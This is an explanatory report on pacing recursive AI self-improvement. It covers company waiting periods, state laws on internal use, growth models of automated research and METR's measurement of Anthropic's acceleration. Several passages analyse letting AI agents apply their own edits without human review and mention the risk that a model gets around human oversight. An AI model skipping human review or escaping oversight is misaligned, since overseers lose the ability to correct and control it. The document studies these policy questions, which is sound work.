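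On 10 November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had concluded that this model had probably not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one assessment is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The forward-looking assessment is more useful as a warning but depends more on the company's own forecast.

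### The measures of November 2026

Anthropic did postpone a training run that month, but described the delay as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and had also paused some model launches.

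Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says this estimate is probably slightly too low.

The gap is so large because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep running smaller experiments with the models they have, so the next model arrives later but may benefit from better methods. The estimate covers only the postponed training run. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could matter more.

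Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and that a qualified agency should be able to extend it.

During the wait, researchers use the previous model. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the previous one, a wait of $L$ days costs

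$$L\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress. With a 14-day wait and a new model that speeds up research by 20%, the company loses 2.3 days. If the new model doubles the speed, it loses seven. A wait therefore does little when models improve in small steps and more when they improve in large ones, which are the steps people would most want time to examine.

The loss recurs with every new model, so the total can exceed one wait. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

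Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. All these estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent evidence. They still suggest that the 14-day wait would slow progress more than the six-week training delay.

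### OpenAI's proposed ceiling on capability

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

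Agreed limits need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

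Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has an exact definition, advantages that most thresholds lack. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a perplexity threshold to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

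A limit on a model's perplexity alone would not capture any progress in scaffolding, as self-editing agents show. The Mendel Gödel Machine greatly improved its coding scores while the model's weights stayed the same, so the model's perplexity on a fixed set of text would have been the same at the end as at the start.

### What state laws require inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of frontier AI models. A law that applied only at release would not cover a model that spent months building its successor in private. Under SB 53, large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using those models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also explain how they review risks and safeguards before using a model extensively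 inside the company. They must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

These duties give the state information, but SB 53 doesn't limit how much AI research a company may automate. A developer could comply while handing most of its research to AI, provided it follows its published framework and reports as required.

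New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Audits could make it harder for a company to describe good practices in its framework and then ignore them.

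A newer California bill, SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would cap the share of computing that the biggest developers may spend on frontier AI research. It would also impose a waiting period after any change to a frontier model's weights. During that time the developer could train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but not use it to automate frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors.

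### Vague boundaries and private computers

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that speeds up a chip's calculations to AI that builds a series of successors without human involvement or understanding. Any rule has to set the point on that spectrum where it starts to apply. The 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps and deciding that none of them counts as an advance. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait assume, "generously", that it applies to every incremental improvement.

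SB 27 deals with this problem by counting time from any change to the weights. This boundary is clearer, but an agent could still rewrite its own scaffolding without restarting the count.

The purpose of the work can also be unclear. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that serve it to users, it made the service cheaper to run, which seems like ordinary product work. If OpenAI then used the freed chips for experiments, the same edit also helped its research. Anyone writing a ban on using new models to improve future ones would have to decide whether it covers such edits.

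Even a precise rule is difficult to enforce when the work happens on a company's own computers, because outsiders can see when the company releases a model but not what its agents did before the release. Amodei's proposed law would place outside evaluators in AI companies, with roughly the access of an employee, to check that safeguards work as described.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and research into new capabilities, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, several times the delay that Gould and Bostock find for a 60-day wait.

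Counting chips is easier than judging ideas, which is an advantage of this approach. But the auditor would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research. An experiment on making a model follow instructions more reliably could make the model both safer and more useful, and a company near its cap would have a strong reason to call the experiment safety work.

### The risk of being overtaken

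A company that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a 60-day wait that postponed superintelligence by about four months would use up a third to two thirds of that lead.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits on AI that improves AI would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The United States would therefore give up less by slowing down, but this effect is weaker the more Chinese companies rely on their own research.

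In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic is doing too little. Anthropic hopes to set an example that its competitors will copy, but Mowshowitz thinks that staying at the front also encourages them to race. Amodei rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

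Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Lifland goes further and favors pausing the research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want development to resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

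## Models of whether improvements compound

Estimates of how many weeks are lost to a waiting period come from models of how AI speeds up its own development. Much of the disagreement between these models is about what happens when one part of research speeds up and another doesn't.

### What an agent gains by not waiting

Written as a formula, Amdahl's law states that if a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

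$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose an edit to an AI company's training software takes 100 hours, of which 20 are human review and 80 are writing, running and testing. If AI makes everything except review ten times faster, the edit takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time at all, review would still take 20 hours, so the edit could never be more than 5 times as fast.

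If the company lets the agent apply the edit without review, the 28 hours fall to 8, a further 3.5-fold speedup. Before AI sped up the other work, skipping review would have cut 100 hours to 80, a 1.25-fold speedup. Permission to skip review is therefore worth more when the AI is faster, as Gwern argued. But the company gets this gain only once, because any further speedup has to come from shortening the remaining 8 hours.

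The gain can also disappear. If skipping review lets through one extra fault in every 50 edits, and each fault takes 1,000 hours to clean up, cleanup adds an average of 20 hours per edit, as much time as the review took.

Waiting for review matters most when each edit depends on the one before. An agent fixing unrelated bugs can start on the next while people review the last, but an agent improving its own improvement routine has to wait, because the next round should run on the new version. People still limit the pace when the bugs are unrelated, because engineers who stop writing code and only review it can handle only five times as many edits, the same ceiling as before. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) similarly argues that once AI can do 95% of research tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%.

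### The growth equation

Amdahl's law describes a job that stays equally hard. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and it also produces better tools for doing more research. Economists describe both effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be software capability, meaning how much a company can do with a given amount of computing, and let $I$ be the research input. The growth rate of $A$ is then

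$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto I^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research. It is usually at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and software becomes four times as capable, the same research effort produces half the growth rate as before.

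With a fixed staff, growth keeps slowing down. Now suppose AI does all the research, and doubling $A$ lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then $I$ is proportional to $A$, and

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, slows down if it is less than 1, and stays exponential if it is exactly 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. It takes two papers to double the software's efficiency, which allows the same chips to run twice as many researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, and the outcome depends on how many more:

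| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Time | Papers needed if each doubling is 1.5 times as hard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the slower case, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. In the faster case, successive doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, so an unlimited number of them would take eight months in total. Capability can't become infinite, so at some point improvements must get much harder to find, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

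Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson calculate that if $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### A fixed number of chips

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* combines the two inputs as

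$$I = \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If labour rises in proportion to $A$ while the number of chips stays the same, $I$ rises only in proportion to $A^{0.55}$. The condition for accelerating growth then becomes

$$0.55 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

so $\lambda/\beta$ has to be greater than about 1.82.

Holding the number of chips fixed can turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. Suppose $\lambda/\beta = 1.2$ (an illustrative value), $\lambda = 1$, and the first doubling takes 30 days. If chips don't matter, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about nine months. If the number of chips is fixed, $0.55 \times 1.2$ is only 0.66, and each doubling takes 22% longer than the last, though software still doubles six times in just over ten months.

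Redwood Research is unsure of the weights and also considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With $\lambda/\beta = 1.2$, growth slows whether the labour weight is 0.3, 0.55 or 0.7. The weights apply to making the same staff think and work faster, by less than about 30 times. Running more copies of an AI enlarges the staff instead, which Redwood Research considers much less useful than speeding it up. A labour weight of 0.55 may therefore be too high for a workforce that grows mainly by copying.

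Under the same weights, if everyone at a company worked four times as fast, research on algorithms would be only about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

### The case for expecting acceleration

It is possible to estimate $\lambda/\beta$ before AI does the research. When $A$ grows at a steady rate, the extra research input is just enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so

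$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } I}$$

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this ratio from several fields, mostly from work by Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised the overall range to between 1 and 4 because most estimates count only efficiency gains, not new abilities or improvements made after training.

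The researchers whose progress these estimates measure had more chips every year, which probably accounts for some of that progress. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. Multiplying their earlier range by 0.55 gives almost the same result, 0.55 to 2.2. Applying the 0.55 to their final range would count the shortage of chips twice.

Estimates of the ratio range from well below 1 to well above it, so they don't settle whether improvements compound. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an accelerating "software intelligence explosion" at between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI can already do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and people don't intervene. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a more detailed model but relies heavily on the same estimates, so it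 adds little independent evidence about the ratio.

### How far more thinking can replace more chips

With Redwood Research's weights, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Many critics think there is a hard ceiling, because at some point a researcher has to run the experiment to learn whether an idea works. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out this objection with a more general formula:

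$$I = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{labour}^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{compute}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ determines the elasticity of substitution, which is $1/(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is negative, even unlimited labour can raise the speed of research only so far:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
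| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with half the work fixed. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about 0.7 between labour and machinery in American manufacturing, a value that would rule out a long acceleration.

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide, because studies of them measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems that do research could also become smarter and think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

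A sceptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful, and that these need more computing power as models grow. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even as the number of such experiments the world could run fell. This is a reasonable argument against a strict limit, but companies also had far more staff and chips by the end of the decade, so it doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips were fixed.

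A commenter on Davidson's post found a problem with the formula behind these ceilings. If only one slow researcher worked on AI with today's chips, the formula would predict that unlimited superintelligent help could make progress only a few times faster. Today's companies already exceed that limit by a wide margin. The formula gives a sensible ceiling only if labour and chips are in balance at the start, which nobody has shown.

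Davidson expects the true elasticity to be between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would hardly matter at first but could later end an acceleration. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor at AI companies. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more computing per employee, which suggests that computing and labor can easily replace each other. This analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58.

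Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest models grew so quickly, yet companies didn't replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity became −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

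These results are about as far apart as they could be, and the data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff figures include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests that in 2024 OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

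The most restrictive version leaves out labour. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the same growth equation with computing for experiments as the only research input, partly to keep the model simple. If this assumption were literally true, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not affect the growth of $A$.

### A calibration from 2026

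Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In the notation used here, their condition is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{R}$ is how strongly research input responds to more capable AI, and $\varepsilon_{C}$ is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If AI labour is the only input and rises in proportion to $A$, the last two terms multiply to 1. With fixed chips and Redwood Research's weights, they multiply to 0.55.

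Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale based on many benchmarks. They set $\lambda/\beta$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input each seem to have tripled every year. They set $\varepsilon_{C}$ at 6.5, so making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. With these values, growth speeds up only if each added point raises research input by at least 15%.

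Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's research staff were reporting that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. A fourfold rise over 16 points averages about 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. To average 15% a point, research would have had to become about ten times as productive.

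Small changes to these numbers can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, counting all kinds of software progress. With the same growth in research input, that estimate puts $\lambda/\beta$ at 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But if staff output only doubled, each point was worth just 4%, which is below both thresholds.

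The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight brought a 19% gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect is growing, so an average below the threshold is only weak evidence that AI is still below it.

The main estimates all have serious weaknesses:

| Quantity | Current estimates | Main weakness |
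|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times for pretraining; 3.5 to 10 times for all software | Outsiders have had little data on training compute since 2024 |
| Yearly growth in research input | Staff 2 to 3 times; chips about 3.3 times | Staff counts mix researchers with others, and companies don't publish how they divide spending |
| Gain in research input per index point | About 9% | Relies on staff guesses about their own output |
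| Response of capability to better algorithms | 6.5 | Assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale |
| Substitution between labour and computing | 2.58 or close to zero | Depends on how researchers measure experiments |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. If so, better algorithms would help a company much less if it had stopped adding chips, and the 6.5 figure would be too high for that case.

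An acceleration could also be real but short if AI improves only the parts of the software that are easy to test. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call a short acceleration like this a growth spurt. They also find it plausible that AI progress will accelerate in coding and mathematics before it does in work that is harder to check.

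More capable AI could ease the limit on chips by bringing in revenue that pays for more computing and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software. It can also run into obstacles outside the company. For example, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's nine authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their uncertainty seems justified, given how easily the result changes.

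### Whether research judgement is the last bottleneck

None of these models describes in much detail what people would still do. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. If progress depends mostly on choosing the right problems, it could remain slow however quickly agents write code.

Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, work that Claude does well.

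Epoch AI's article only partly supports the idea that software progress comes from incremental work. It suggests that most of this progress may come from better data, and cleaning and testing data sounds incremental. But if a handful of changes account for much of the measured efficiency gain, finding them mattered a great deal, and an agent that only fixed what broke might have missed them.

Anthropic also argues that AI progress would compound even if Claude never developed good judgement, because people could spend most of their time on the single-digit percentage of work that sets the direction. But Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating the rest. If setting the direction makes up 5% of the work and people do it no faster, research can become at most 20 times as fast. For progress to keep accelerating past that limit, AI would have to take over some of that 5% or help people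 do it faster.

The growth equation is less restrictive, because fixed human judgement makes acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the 0.55 weight on labour splits into 0.40 for work that AI can do and 0.15 for human judgement. Growth then speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 2.5, compared with 1.82 when AI does everything.

The time people spend on judgement is a poor guide to its importance, especially when chips are scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. An experienced researcher picks experiments that lead to a discovery 10% of the time, and an agent picks ones that do so 5% of the time. Even if the agent writes code instantly, it makes 5 discoveries a month instead of 10, because the chips can't run any more experiments. Good judgement is one of the main ways to get more out of fixed computing power, so the arguments about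 judgement and chips partly overlap.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared the answers. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

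The rise is informative because every model faced the same moments. The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Picking the next step in an investigation is also much easier than deciding which investigation to start.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

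Chen and colleagues divide the difficulty of setting research directions into checking whether a result is good and deciding what is worth checking. The supervision experiment shows how far agents can get when people have dealt with both. With better tests, AI could do more of the checking, but a company can't learn from a test score that it should be working on a different problem. So judgement is probably a bottleneck, though not necessarily the last one, since a company with excellent automated judgement could still run out of chips.

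### What applying edits can change

Letting an AI apply its own edits mostly raises the research input $I$ by a fixed amount. If this removes enough waiting to effectively double research labour, growth with fixed chips becomes $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, times as fast. In the earlier example with $\lambda/\beta = 1.2$, each doubling still takes 22% longer than the last, so growth returns to its old pace after about two doublings. The company reaches every later level of capability sooner, but its growth still slows down. If $\lambda/\beta$ were 2.5 instead, growth would accelerate with or without the extra labour, and letting the AI apply its own edits would make the acceleration happen sooner.

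The one exception is when people have to carry out every change by hand, because their working hours then limit $I$ however many AI researchers the company runs. Better software brings more suggestions than anyone can use, and labour can't rise in proportion to $A$. Letting the AI apply its own edits removes this limit, and $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the number of chips then determine whether growth accelerates. Applied edits can therefore be necessary for compounding growth but not sufficient. The same reasoning applies to both a single agent that rewrites itself and the collection of separate services that Drexler described.

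Applied edits can also avoid some of the delay from training new models. Eth and Davidson point out that long training runs could slow progress even when $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an unlimited series of runs takes 20 months in total. At 75%, the total is eight months. An edit to an agent's scaffolding can take effect in minutes, so improvements can continue between training runs. But these edits only bring out abilities the model already has, so the next large improvement eventually requires a new model.

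## Measured effects on the pace of AI progress

Models of compounding growth require an estimate of how fast AI is improving now, and AI companies hold most of the data. METR got unusually good access to it for its assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

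Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

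| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

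METR's figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would give less reason to distrust the 1.9.

The comparison also depends on the starting period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies began to use more reinforcement learning. METR's earlier period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's doubling seems to start from a pace that was already fast. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code in 2024, so progress can nearly double for reasons other than AI doing the research.

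The rise might also be partly a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one leap with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redraws METR's graph in several ways and reports that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

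AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, which was therefore about 15 points a year. If Anthropic gained the extra 14 points from a single jump, AECI should rise by about 15 points over the next year, but if the pace itself has changed, it should rise by about 29.

On an index like this, steady exponential progress looks like a straight line, and compounding growth would make the line keep getting steeper. A single change of pace, even a permanent one, isn't compounding growth. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public data show one change of slope, which isn't enough to establish whether there will be a second. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year,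 but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

### How much credit AI deserves

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

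Readers can't check how METR weighed these explanations. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. Even if training compute is ruled out as a cause, Anthropic may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments. The company has a strong reason to do so if AI lets researchers test ideas faster.

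Suppose AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive and the company responds by giving them $K$ times as much computing. With Redwood Research's weights for labour and computing, the rate of software progress rises by a factor of

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

If $K$ is 3, the extra productivity alone makes progress 1.83 times as fast, and the extra chips raise that to 3 times. Counted in doublings, labour contributes 55% of the gain and computing 45%. Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in the same proportions, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research computing, with the other 20% coming from other causes.

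The split depends on how much computing Anthropic added. If chips get more expensive as a company buys more of them, it will buy fewer than $K$ times as many. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's estimate that the cost of extra computing would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI to receive 80% of the combined credit. In that case, a company whose researchers had become four times as productive would give them only about 1.5 times as much computing.

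Tadepalli finds such a small response implausible, but bases this on what a sensible company would do rather than on measurements of what Anthropic did. METR didn't verify how Anthropic allocates its compute. It had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now proposes that the public track three things, including compute allocation, and provides a first snapshot. A few years of such figures would help settle the argument.

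METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then the whole gain is due to AI, since without it Anthropic would have had neither the chips nor the faster researchers. Estimating the effect of a cap on research computing requires Tadepalli's split. In the example with $K = 3$, holding computing at its old level would leave progress 1.83 times as fast.

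### Google's steady index

Google has found no significant acceleration in its AI research, despite its heavy use of AI-written code. This matches Google DeepMind's internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

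A single model above the trend line is hard to interpret because it could reflect the start of a faster trend, a one-time gain from a bigger budget, or luck. Outsiders had similar trouble interpreting Mythos's result until METR could add later, unreleased models to the graph.

The two companies may be moving at different speeds, but each used its own index and its own idea of normal progress, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 on data from one company. If both companies had sped up by a factor of 1.3, Google might reasonably call the change insignificant, and METR would not be surprised to find it at Anthropic. A fair comparison would score both companies' internal models on one index over the same dates.

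AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, so Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that self-improvement was a major factor in Google DeepMind's gains does not necessarily mean that progress has accelerated. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that research input must triple every year to keep the old pace. If more staff and chips double the input and AI supplies the remaining factor of 1.5, the capability index keeps rising in a straight line, whereas without AI it would have started to flatten.

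By the same reasoning, AI could be contributing more at Anthropic than the acceleration there suggests. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than the index because it came from an interview and included no measurement of AI's contribution.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Uplift is the amount of work people complete with AI divided by the amount they would complete without it. A company's researchers need an uplift well above 2 to double its overall progress, because their work is only one of the inputs to that progress.

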